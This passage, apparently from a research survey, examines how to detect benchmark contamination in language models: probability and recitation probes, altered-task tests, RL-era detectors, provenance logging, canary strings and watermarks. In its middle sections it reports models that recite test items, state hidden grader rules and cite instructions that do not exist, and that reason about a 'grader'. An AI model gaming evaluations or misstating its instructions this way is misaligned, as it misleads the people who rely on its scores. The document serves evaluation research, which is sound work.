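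The detector takes about 15 minutes to process 1,000 examples on one older graphics processor. At that speed, it would take about 20 hours to process the 81,920 questions of a SPICE run and about ten years to process the 350 million texts in the Olmo search.

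## Looking for signs of exposure in the model's behaviour

Searching by wording or by meaning requires the training data, which most companies don't publish. An outsider can still run the model and look for signs that it was exposed to the test during training. The main methods are to measure the probability the model assigns to the test's text, to check whether it can fill in parts of the test that the evaluator has withheld, and to change the test items and see whether the score falls.

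### Probability and completion

An evaluator who can read the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens can calculate how well it predicts a test item. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is 10 if the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1/10, and 2 if it gives each token a probability of 1/2. Pretraining lowers the perplexity of the text it uses, so an unusually low value on a test item suggests that the model trained on it. A variant called Min-K% uses only the least predictable tokens. In the baker problem, one of these would be the 70 in "sells 70 rolls", because nothing before it determines the number.

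Plain, formulaic text has low perplexity even when it is new, so it is hard to say what counts as unusually low. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Keep Evaluation Fair* that a detector relying on perplexity alone was right only 40–50% of the time on programming benchmarks. For their own detector, they fine-tune a "shadow" model on half of a benchmark, so they know which items it has seen. They then train a classifier to tell the two halves apart by the shadow model's perplexity, how closely its code resembles the reference solution, and whether the code passes the tests.

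The detector was tested on StarCoder-7B, whose pretraining data contained 108 known items from the benchmark APPS. StarCoder's score on those items was 4.9 times its score on the others. The detector found more than 65% of the 108. Since all of them had leaked, this result doesn't measure how often the detector would wrongly flag a clean item. The shadow model trains on the test items themselves, so the classifier learns to recognise the effects of copies, not of semantic duplicates.

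A completion test needs only the model's output. An evaluator could supply "A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells" and see whether the model continues with "70 rolls". Many models would guess the closing question, "How many are left?", even without having seen the item, because it is a stock phrase. A model could also guess the 70 by luck, but it would not guess such details correctly across hundreds of items.

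### Models that recite the next test question

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a stricter version of the completion test, in which the prompt contains no part of the text that the model has to produce:

1. Give a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) a few solved examples and one test question.
2. Let it answer, and turn off the signals that normally end its output, so that it keeps writing.
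3. Compare each question it writes with the rest of the test set, leaving out any item in the prompt.
4. Count an item as leaked only if the output contains the complete question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, together.

The matching ignores capitalization and spacing but accepts no paraphrases or equivalent answers. For HumanEval, the model must reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that works doesn't count. The paper applied the probe to 20 benchmarks and four public base models, from DeepSeek, Tencent, Xiaomi and Baidu. The table shows the percentage of leaked items in each of six benchmarks.

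| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA, school science | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| MATH-500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

General ability can't explain some of the outputs from ERNIE and MiMo. After answering one OpenBookQA question, ERNIE wrote out 15 more in the order of the test set, and 14 of them matched the originals completely. Both models reproduced a HumanEval problem with its original misspelling, "examble".

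A few matches have a cause other than exposure. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can write the other. All four models "leaked" 13–14% of it, and the paper does not treat this as evidence of exposure.

A low rate is much harder to interpret, and the paper warns that finding no matches doesn't prove the training data was clean. The strict rule can miss a lot, as it did with HumanEval+, which has the same 164 questions as HumanEval but different reference solutions. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the questions, but only 6.1% counted as leaked because the code had to match too.

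### Marking leaked items wrong

The paper also recalculated each model's score with every leaked item marked wrong, and called the result the Anti-Hack score. These are the averages over the 20 benchmarks:

| Model | Original score | Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

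ERNIE fell from first place to last. More than a third of the small losses for Hy3-preview and DeepSeek came from WinoGrande, so those two models depended on leaked items even less than the table suggests.

The adjustment is harsh because it assumes that a model would have failed every leaked item it had not seen. ERNIE recited 427 of the 500 OpenBookQA items, so its Anti-Hack score is 14.2%, even though it answered 71 of the other 73 (97%) correctly. On GPQA, it answered 76% of the recited items and 50% of the rest correctly. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole benchmark. The leak therefore seems to have added about 9 points to ERNIE's GPQA score of 59%, while the adjustment subtracts 26.

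If we score ERNIE only on the items it didn't recite, its average is about 84%, still the highest of the four. That figure may be too high, since ERNIE may have trained on some of those items too. The leak is beyond reasonable doubt, but ERNIE falls to last place only if leaked items get no credit.

### Training on the test and training towards it

The paper calls the leaking of test items into training "benchleaking", and distinguishes it from benchmaxxing, in which developers train on similar examples, tune the model to the answer format, or guess what a grader rewards. A model that trained on test items may reproduce them exactly, while a benchmaxxed model scores high on the original test but lower on altered or freshly written items.

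Model-written data doesn't always fit this division. The training data of Soofi S included paraphrased GPQA questions, which count as benchleaking because they were test items that entered training. But a model that memorized the paraphrases would recite those, and the strict matching rule would reject its output.

### Altered coding tasks

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, tests coding agents for benchmaxxing by altering 89 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's tasks as written from scratch and never merged into the public projects they concern, which limits contamination. MaxxBench changes a task's requirements or starting code, for example by asking for lowercase filenames, and updates the reference solution and grading tests to match.

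*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones. With only 89 tasks, the random error on each drop could be as large as 7 points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points.

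The paper suggests that the models may have overfitted to the benchmark, but the altered tasks could also be harder, which can lower scores a lot. When Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced an earlier version of a coding benchmark with larger tasks and stricter grading, the scores of six leading models fell by 9 to 26 points. Asking for lowercase filenames adds little difficulty, but an agent could still fail because it follows a habit from ordinary programming and overlooks the instruction. That would be a real weakness unrelated to having seen the benchmark.

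To separate these causes, an evaluator needs a reference model of similar ability that cannot have seen the original tasks, perhaps because its training ended before their publication. The useful quantity is then the difference between the two drops:

excess drop = (suspect's original score − its altered score) − (reference's original score − its altered score)

If the suspect model falls from 84% to 68% and the reference model from 80% to 70%, the excess drop is 6 points, and added difficulty probably accounts for the other 10. The MaxxBench replication had no such reference model. Its two models differ by only 2.5 points, which could mean both had similar exposure or the altered tasks are harder for all models.

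### Rules that appear only in the hidden tests

Coding benchmarks usually grade an agent's work with tests the agent can't see. These tests sometimes check for requirements that aren't in the instructions, and an agent that knows about those requirements may have seen the task before. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists flawed tests and training leakage among the reasons for abandoning that widely used benchmark.

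In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such hidden rules in 23.3% of its attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench, and treated them as part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the original rule. This is strong evidence of exposure, because a model that had only guessed a sensible rule should drop it when the task contradicts it.

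*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in two ways, with one attempt per task and an automatic judge to spot the rules:

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task normally | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| When prompted to list its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Music textbooks give standard ranges for each voice, which weakens this example as evidence of exposure. In another task, about measuring radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction and had a physical reason for making it. It decided against the correction, citing a prohibition in its "instructions", although the task contained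 no such prohibition. It then submitted a value that the hidden test accepts.

The new behaviour in K3.1 Pro probably came from post-training. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model is a post-trained version of K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that the two share the same base and that Moonshot says it used substantially more reinforcement learning for the new version. If the tasks or close relatives of them were among the training environments, the model could have learned the hidden rules from the reward by trial and error, without reading the test programs. A more capable model may also be better at guessing what a grader will reward, which could explain some of the increase in the replication.

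Kimi-K3 showed signs of training on graded tasks. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes 2,544 attempts at biology tasks, in which the model often reasoned about a "grader" even when there was none. This suggests a habit formed in training, but it doesn't suggest that the model knew any particular test.

### Why reinforcement learning leaves weaker traces

Perplexity can reveal that a model saw a test item during pretraining or ordinary fine-tuning, because both make the training text more probable. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead makes the model's own successful attempts more probable. It does not directly raise the probability of the question's wording or the benchmark's reference solution, so a model can practise a test item many times without becoming able to recite it.

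Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors on models they had trained on half of each benchmark. Some detectors worked reasonably well on models trained to imitate worked solutions to the test questions, but all of them did worse after the models also went through reinforcement learning. When the researchers started from advanced reasoning models, almost every detector performed close to random guessing. The contaminated models were also more confident on similar questions they had not seen, so the seen and unseen halves of a benchmark no longer looked very different.

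### The Self-Critique detector

*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for this kind of training. The detector relies on the tendency of reinforcement learning to narrow a model's answers to a few well-rewarded lines of reasoning. A model that has practised a question should therefore be less able to solve it in another way.

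The detector, called Self-Critique, works as follows:

1. The model answers the question, always choosing its most probable next token.
2. The detector records the entropy at each token, which measures how uncertain the model was. The entropy is 0 if the model was certain of the next token, and about 0.69 if it was torn equally between two.
3. The model sees its first answer and an instruction to solve the question differently. The detector records the entropies again.
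4. It compares the two lists of entropies, E₁ and E₂:

score = cos(E₁, E₂) × (length of shorter answer / length of longer answer)

Before taking the cosine, the detector pads the shorter list with zeros. If the cosine is 0.9 and the answers have 400 and 500 tokens, the score is 0.9 × 400/500 = 0.72. A high score means the model answered in much the same way despite the instruction, which suggests it practised the question. The method needs token probabilities, but those of the three most probable tokens at each step are nearly enough.

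Tao and colleagues tested it on two years of AIME problems and two kinds of logic puzzle. They put half of the AIME problems from each year into the reinforcement learning data and kept the other half as clean items. They trained on existing puzzles and generated new ones as clean items. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random practised item a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the average AUC over the four tests.

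| Detector | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the model's answer | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Min-K% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Recall, the best of the older detectors | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Self-Critique finds a signal that the older detectors mostly miss, but an AUC of 0.70 is far too low for judging single items. If the scores of practised and clean items follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean items would catch only about 18% of the practised ones. The results are also uncertain. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the detector compared 15 practised items with 15 clean ones, and its AUC of 0.72 has a random error of about 0.09. On a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, its average AUC was only 0.60.

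Detection is harder still if the test was also in the model's pretraining data. Tao and colleagues added half of the GSM8K test to the reinforcement learning data of a small Qwen2.5 model that had probably already been pretrained on the benchmark. Self-Critique worked much better on the items with the weakest signs of earlier exposure than on GSM8K as a whole.

### Applying these tests to self-written curricula

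In all these detector experiments, the contaminated models trained on the test items themselves. A self-generated curriculum may contain only equivalents of those items, in which case a completion probe would have no memorized test text to find. Self-Critique might react to practice on equivalents, but Tao and colleagues did not test this. They also found that reinforcement learning can make a model's answers to clean questions less varied, so heavy practice on one template might raise the Self-Critique score for every item built on it, including items with no duplicate in the curriculum.

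Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model trained on copies of a test, a 40% chance that it trained only on equivalents, and a 40% chance that it trained on neither. Suppose also that a completion probe gets the model to recite items in 60% of cases where it trained on copies, and gives a false alarm in 1% of other cases. If the probe finds nothing, the chance of copies falls to 9% and the other two possibilities rise to 45% each. The evaluator still can't tell whether the model trained on equivalents.

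The probe is more useful on the base model, before self-play begins. A positive result identifies test items that the proposer could recall when writing tasks, so those items should not count as new in a later evaluation. The Qwen2.5 model behind the Absolute Zero Reasoner would be an obvious one to probe.

Alteration tests still work to some extent, because they don't depend on memorized text. How well they work depends on how far the changes go beyond what the model has practised. The experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues give a rough idea of this, if we treat the unseen half of each benchmark as an altered version of the seen half. On MBPP, the gap between the halves was 14 points after training on exact copies, but only 1.5 points, well within the random error, after training on semantic duplicates. On MuSR, the gap was less than a point after either kind of training, so an alteration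 test using new mysteries written from the same template would have missed the exposure.

Changing the numbers in the baker problem can therefore expose a memorized answer, but not practice on a template. Changing the template can expose that narrow practice, but it also makes the items harder or easier in ways that are difficult to measure. The best baseline for a self-taught model is the same model before self-play. If the gap between its scores on original and altered items widens during self-play, the curriculum probably favoured the originals. If the gap doesn't widen, the model may have gained a general skill, or the curriculum may have covered the altered versions too.

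Self-play also leaves one trace that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't. Because the proposer writes the questions, training makes it more likely to write the kinds that earned a reward. An outsider with the model's released parameters could run the proposer thousands of times and search the output for semantic duplicates of test items. But the proposer changes during training, so the final version may no longer produce the tasks it wrote early on, including any that duplicated test items.

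## Recording where generated training data came from

Tasks that a proposer writes early in training are lost unless the developer saves them. A developer who saves only the tasks can search them by wording and by meaning, but those searches can miss test information that entered through the generator's memory, its instructions, or the rule for selecting tasks. To trace these routes, the developer needs a provenance record, which logs the generator that produced each training example, the generator's inputs, and the rule used to select the example.

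### What to record for each task

The table shows what a full record could contain for one task in a system like SPICE, where a model writes questions about documents.

| Field | Example entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Task and answer | "A potter fills 12 shelves with 8 bowls each and sells 70 bowls. How many are left?" Answer: 26 | Resemblance to test items |
| Generator | The model's name and its exact version, after round 212 of training | Memory |
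| Prompt and settings | The full instructions and the random seed | Targeting |
| Seed examples and documents | The text and source of a passage about a pottery market | Source material |
| Checker | The version of the program that verified the answer, and its verdict | Errors in the answers |
| Reward or filter | 4 of 8 attempts succeeded; reward 1; no reference problems | Selection |
| Time | When the model wrote the task, when the developer selected it, and when the model's own training data ended | Whether the test item existed by then |

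The record has to include any reference problems that the reward depends on. CompassPlay's 32 mathematics problems influenced every coding task in its curriculum but never appeared in a prompt, so a log of prompts would leave them out.

*NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which presents a framework for generating synthetic data, recommends keeping rejected examples too, because developers select synthetic data as well as generate it. If a filter kept 60% of the tasks that resembled a benchmark and 10% of the others, an auditor could detect this from the rejected tasks. The paper also lists model aliases as useful details, but an alias such as "latest" can refer to different models over time, so an auditor needs the exact version.

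This information is hard to reconstruct later. *IndustryLLM* (2026), a paper about a model for industrial procurement, presents examples of generated data but has not established which sources, prompt templates and runs produced them. It lists the records that would be needed, which for generated questions include the model version, its eight attempts at each question, the raw scores and the threshold for keeping a question.

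Text records of the tasks take little space. At 10 kilobytes per task, the 81,920 questions of a SPICE run would fill about 0.8 gigabytes. Saving the generators takes much more space because self-play keeps changing the model. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so copies from all 640 rounds would fill about 9 terabytes. A developer could save every twentieth copy, about 450 gigabytes in total, and recompute the others when necessary. But recomputing them exactly can be difficult, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order.

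### A test item that passes through three models

The records of datasets and models link up into a lineage graph, in which an arrow from X to Y means that a developer used X to make Y. Here the baker problem (12 trays of 8 rolls, with 70 sold) enters the training data of one model and influences a third:

```
Web page that quotes the baker problem
      |   pretraining
      v
Model A
      |   writes: 12 shelves, 8 bowls on each, 70 sold
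      v
Dataset 1
      |   training
      v
Model B
      |   writes: 15 vases, 6 stems in each, 40 given away
      v
Dataset 2
      |   training
      v
Model C, which an evaluator tests on the baker problem
```

Dataset 2 contains no duplicate of the baker problem, since the vase problem uses different numbers. But Model B may write more problems of this type than it would have without Dataset 1, and Model C would then get extra practice on the template because the template was in the test. The chemistry simulator that trained on test spectra passed on information in a similar way, through simulated spectra of other molecules.

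An auditor would work backwards:

1. The record for the vase problem contains Model B's name, a prompt asking for a two-step word problem, and no seed examples. None of this looks suspicious.
2. Model B's training record leads to Dataset 1, where a search by meaning finds the potter problem.
3. The record for the potter problem leads to Model A. A text search of Model A's pretraining data finds the web page.

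If Model B's developer doesn't publish its training data, the auditor can't get past the first step. A record identifies the generator but not the data the generator was trained on, so its completeness depends on the records of every model upstream.

Even a complete graph answers only some of an auditor's questions:

| Question | Can the auditor answer it from complete records? |
|---|---|
| Which training tasks came from a page that quotes a test item? | Yes |
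| Which tasks should the developer remove if Model A turns out to be contaminated? | Yes, including those of later models |
| Did test items help decide which tasks to keep? | Yes, if the record includes the reference problems |
| Did Model A remember the baker problem when it wrote the potter problem? | No, only that it could have |
| Would Model C have solved the baker problem anyway? | No, this requires training a second model without the suspect tasks |

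If complete records show no path from a test item, or from any version of it, to Model C, the item can't have influenced Model C's training. But even if there is a path, the item may have had no influence. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), an audit of synthetic speech data, describes a record of how data was generated as a prerequisite for attributing a model's behaviour to that data, not as attribution itself.

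Dates can sometimes make up for missing records. If Dataset 2 was complete by March and someone wrote a test item in May, none of the dataset's tasks can derive from that item. Knowing only that Model B's training ended before May isn't enough, because a prompt, document or filter used later could still bring in the item. Even tasks from March could derive from an older problem that the item's author relied on.

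### A lineage graph of public datasets

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, reconstructed a graph of this kind for public post-training datasets. AI agents read each dataset's documentation, including papers, code repositories and blog posts. They recorded the name of each data source, how the dataset's makers had used it, the supporting evidence and a confidence rating. People reviewed the low-confidence results. Starting from 83 widely used datasets, the agents found 430 datasets and 971 links.

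Nineteen datasets contained benchmark items. Caco-1.3M contained 37.95% of Omni-Math, a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics. The items came from contaminated datasets upstream; the makers of Caco-1.3M had not included Omni-Math directly. Mathematics datasets had an average depth of 2.92 in the graph, compared with 1.05 for general-purpose ones, so a leak can spread unnoticed through more steps.

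The graph relies on what dataset makers wrote down, and all of its nodes are datasets. A dataset that a model generated from memory would therefore seem to have no source. The graph can show how copied problems spread, but it would miss the step from Model A's parameters to Dataset 1.

### Tracing text back to its source

If the training data is public, an auditor can also start from text a model wrote and look for its source. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, which does this for the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models. For the largest model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

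The tool uses an index that sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. For each position in the model's output, one lookup finds the longest exact match. The tool keeps the longest and rarest matches, retrieves up to 10 documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation. The whole process takes 4.46 seconds on average for a response of about 458 tokens. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top-ranked document at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

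In one case, OLMo correctly solved a problem from AIME 2024, and the tool found a calculation from OLMo's solution word for word in the post-training data. The calculation was the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which appears in many problems, so the match isn't evidence that the AIME problem had leaked. The tool's developers warn against treating a retrieved document as the cause of an output.

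Exact matching works less well once a model has changed the text. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, took fragments of code, replaced some recurring names with random strings, and searched for the originals among 100,000 code snippets. They compared OLMoTrace with their own hybrid search, which finds 100 candidates by embedding and then ranks them by the short character sequences they share with the fragment. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks in percent, so a method scores 100 if the true source always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

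| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Hybrid search |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 99.3 |

A longer fragment contains more changed names, which break up the exact matches. The comparison may favour the hybrid search slightly, because its scores come from a test that left half of the fragments unchanged. But when Gurioli and colleagues raised the chance of replacing each name from 10% to 60%, the hybrid search lost only 4 points on average, so the unchanged fragments can't explain most of the gap. Many semantic duplicates are programs that do the same thing with different code. Gurioli and colleagues did not test programs of this kind, because such a program may have no single source.

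A model may also reproduce text that an exact search can't find in its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) identified sequences that a model could complete, removed them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them, partly because near-duplicates remained and partly because some sequences followed predictable patterns.

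### Canary strings and planted facts

Benchmark authors can put a canary string, a unique code, in their files so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the idea in 2022, and other benchmarks adopted it.

Canary strings work only if developers filter for them. According to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and several Claude models, including Opus 4.5, can reproduce the BIG-bench string. This shows that they trained on text containing the string, but that text may have been a blog post about evaluations rather than the benchmark. Google filters by the text of benchmark questions instead. The post calls this weaker because it misses benchmarks that Google didn't think to exclude, while a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini considers it stronger because it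 also catches copied questions that have lost their string. Developers could filter for both the strings and the question text.

A canary string is unlikely to survive rewriting because it sits beside the questions. A model that paraphrases a page can leave the string out, and a proposer that has memorized a question can write a version without it. Developers therefore have to filter for the string before generating new text.

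Privacy researchers use the word "canary" for an unusual text that they plant in training data to see whether information about it leaks. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, looked for such leaks in the synthetic text that a model wrote after training. Models memorized random-looking canaries but rarely echoed them in synthetic text, so detecting them there took about eight times as many repetitions as detecting them in the model directly. Using only the synthetic text, the researchers could tell planted texts from others with an AUC of 0.71 on one dataset and 0.66 on another. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes one way to score a planted text c against synthetic examples d₁, d₂ and so on:

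score = the average of the k highest values of similarity(c, dᵢ)

These results suggest that synthetic text can carry information about its generator's training data even when it contains no copies of that data. They also suggest that a planted text's absence from the output is only weak evidence that the generator was not trained on it.

Invented facts should survive rewriting better than random strings, because a good paraphrase keeps the facts. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events, write documents about them in five styles and create questions that a model should be unable to answer without those documents. Identifiers link each question to its document, outline and original event. Training on the documents improved models' answers, although some results suggest that part of the gain came from learning the style of the fictional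 data. A benchmark author could plant such facts as markers in a test of knowledge. In a mathematics problem, however, a rewriting model can remove a marker such as an invented town and keep the solution method.

### Watermarks in benchmarks and in generated text

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, put one into benchmark questions before release:

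1. At each token, a secret key and the two preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half.
2. A language model rephrases the questions, with a bias towards green tokens.
3. To test a suspect model, the benchmark's author feeds it the questions and counts how often its most likely next token is green.

A clean model should choose green about half the time. In one test, a contaminated model chose it in 53% of about 47,000 predictions. With that many predictions, even this small excess is 13 standard deviations above chance.

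The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens, with watermarked questions mixed in. The table shows how much scores rose when the questions appeared four or eight times in the training data. It also gives the test's p-value, which is the probability that a model not trained on the questions would produce a signal at least as strong.

| Benchmark | Four exposures | Eight exposures |
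|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | +4.3 points, p = 0.001 | +9.5 points, p = 0.000003 |
| ARC-Challenge | +3.1 points, p = 0.06 | +9.9 points, p = 0.00003 |
| 5,000 MMLU questions | +5.1 points, p = 0.000002 | +10.2 points, p below 10⁻¹² |

The test therefore reliably detects contamination that has raised the score by about 10 points or more, but it can miss smaller gains on short benchmarks. The paper incorrectly describes the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model is clean. That probability also depends on how common contamination is.

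In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) detected that a model had trained on a benchmark even when it had seen the benchmark only once. They made several watermarked paraphrases of each question, released one and kept the others private. A model that trained on the public version should predict it better than the private ones. They tested a model that had seen four benchmarks once each, with each benchmark making up less than 0.001% of its training data, and the p-values ranged from 0.000007 to 0.0007. The test raised no false alarms on models that had not seen the questions.

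Both tests detect traces of specific wording, so a paraphrase would weaken or remove the signal. Sander and colleagues acknowledge that someone could evade detection by rephrasing the questions. A task generator can also rephrase them, even if nobody is trying to evade detection.

Developers can also watermark a generator's output to help identify models trained on it. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model write watermarked solutions to mathematics problems and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,352 of them. The watermark was detectable in the smaller model with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁰, but the experiment covered only one generation, from one model to the next. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), a second round of fine-tuning roughly halved the signal. In the three-model example, a watermark on Model A's text could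 reveal that Model B trained on it, but the signal might be too weak to detect in Model C. The watermark also would not show which test items Model A had seen.

### Recognising model-written text

When data has no record at all, a curator may at least want to know whether models wrote it. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, measure three properties of a collection of texts: variety of vocabulary, the share of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models disagree about the text's predictability. They combine these into a vector f and calculate its distance from the average μ of human-written reference texts:

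score = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here Σ describes how the three measurements vary together in the reference texts. The method doesn't train on examples from any generator. To test it on an unfamiliar family of generators, the researchers removed any related model from the panel of three. The AUC was 0.823, 0.892 and 0.958 for three families, and 0.934 for a fourth, which had no relative in the panel.

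These results are weak because each test compared only 12 human-written documents with 12 generated ones, and repeated runs differed by 0.05 to 0.15. The generators were also tiny, with at most 135 million parameters, so the detector may do worse on fluent text from current models. Without optimization, the panel needs 3,700 to 7,000 processor-hours per billion tokens.

Rewriting affects this detector differently from the other tools, because a human-written page may become easier to recognise as model-written after a model paraphrases it. However, the detector can't identify the model or the original page. It also doesn't help with a self-generated curriculum, where the tasks are already known to be model-written.

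### What developers disclose

The most open developers publish enough for outsiders to reconstruct much of a lineage graph. The *K2-Horizon* release includes 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 checkpoints, training logs and the code that generated the synthetic text. For the later training stages, it points to software that can regenerate the data. A new run would probably produce different examples, so an auditor looking for a particular test item would need the original files. Arcee's report on Trinity Large gives the amount of synthetic text and names the company that produced it, but this isn't enough to trace a single task.

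Developers of closed models usually describe their procedure instead of releasing their data. Anthropic published the filter it used for Claude Opus 4.5, so Spiesberger and colleagues could test the same rule on Olmo 3's data. But outsiders can't check what the filter removed from Anthropic's data or what it missed. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* points out that Anthropic's public statements often imply that it filters out documents that contain canary strings, although Opus 4.5 can reproduce one. Google gave even less detail about its filter for Gemini 2.5.

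The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) proposes a way to grade these summaries for clarity and completeness. Developers use the official template to state whether they used synthetic data and which models generated it. For generators that are not on the market, they also give a general description of the training data, if known. This traces the synthetic data back one step, but a general description wouldn't show whether a generator had been trained on a particular benchmark question.

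Publishing training data also exposes a developer to criticism that closed developers avoid. Outsiders found test puzzles in Olmo 3's data and GPQA questions in Soofi S's because both developers had published the data. Suppose half of open models and half of closed models had trained on leaked test items, and outsiders could detect this in 80% of the affected open models but only 10% of the affected closed ones. They would find contamination in 40% of open models and 5% of closed ones. Comparing developers by their known errors therefore tends to favour those that publish less.

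### Audits and cryptographic proofs

Developers have reasons to keep provenance records private, since the records can reveal prompts, reward designs, customers' documents, and any use of another company's model that violates that company's terms. Under a confidentiality agreement, an outside auditor could search the records for test items without showing those items to the developer. This would protect both the records and the test, but the developer could still omit or change entries before the audit.

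Developers can use cryptographic hashes to make later changes to their records detectable. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the hash. If a developer combines the hashes of all its records in a tree and publishes the hash at the top, it can later prove that any one record was part of the original log. For a log of 81,920 tasks, the proof needs only 17 hashes. The proof doesn't show that the record was truthful or that the log was complete.

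*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) goes further by using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The developer first commits to a set of permitted data, then proves which batches and updates it used in fine-tuning. Related proposals would certify that specific examples were in the training data or that the data had certain statistical properties.

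To show that a test item is new, a developer would have to prove that the training data doesn't contain it. For exact copies, the developer would prove that a text search of the whole dataset found no match. For semantic duplicates, the proof would also have to cover the embedding model and the judge, and their mistakes would affect the result. Zero-knowledge proofs usually take far more computation than the calculation they certify, so a proof for a large training run would take a great deal of computation. If another company's model had written the tasks, that company would also need to provide a proof for its own training data.

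## What can be measured when the test may have been seen or reused

Developers can rarely prove that a test item is new to a model, so evaluators often have to use a test whose history they don't know. The model may have trained on the items. Even if it didn't, the developer may have used the scores to choose among hundreds of versions of the model. Theorists have worked out what evaluators can still learn from a score in each case.

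### A game between a learner and an evaluator

Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, describes exposure to the test as a game between a learner, who builds a model, and an evaluator:

1. Both receive the same random sample of questions with correct answers.
2. The learner builds a model in any way at all, including by memorizing the sample.
3. The evaluator sees the model's answers to the sample questions and nothing else.
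4. The evaluator estimates the model's score on all questions of this kind, counting each one as often as it comes up in use.

Talwar proves that the estimate can be accurate only if a small set of questions accounts for most of the use, and calls such a distribution amenable. Formally, a distribution is amenable if, for every number t, there is a set of at most t questions such that a random question falls outside it with probability at most a_t, where a_t approaches 0 as t grows. Any distribution over a list of separate questions meets this definition, so in practice the important property is how fast a_t falls.

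For question frequencies that follow a power law with exponent θ above 1, Talwar gives a_t = 1/t^(θ − 1) as an upper bound on the share of use that the t most common questions leave uncovered. When the i-th most common question comes up in proportion to 1/i² (θ = 2), the top 100 therefore leave at most 1% uncovered (the exact figure is about 0.6%). If the frequency instead falls as 1/i over a million questions, the top 100 leave 64% uncovered.

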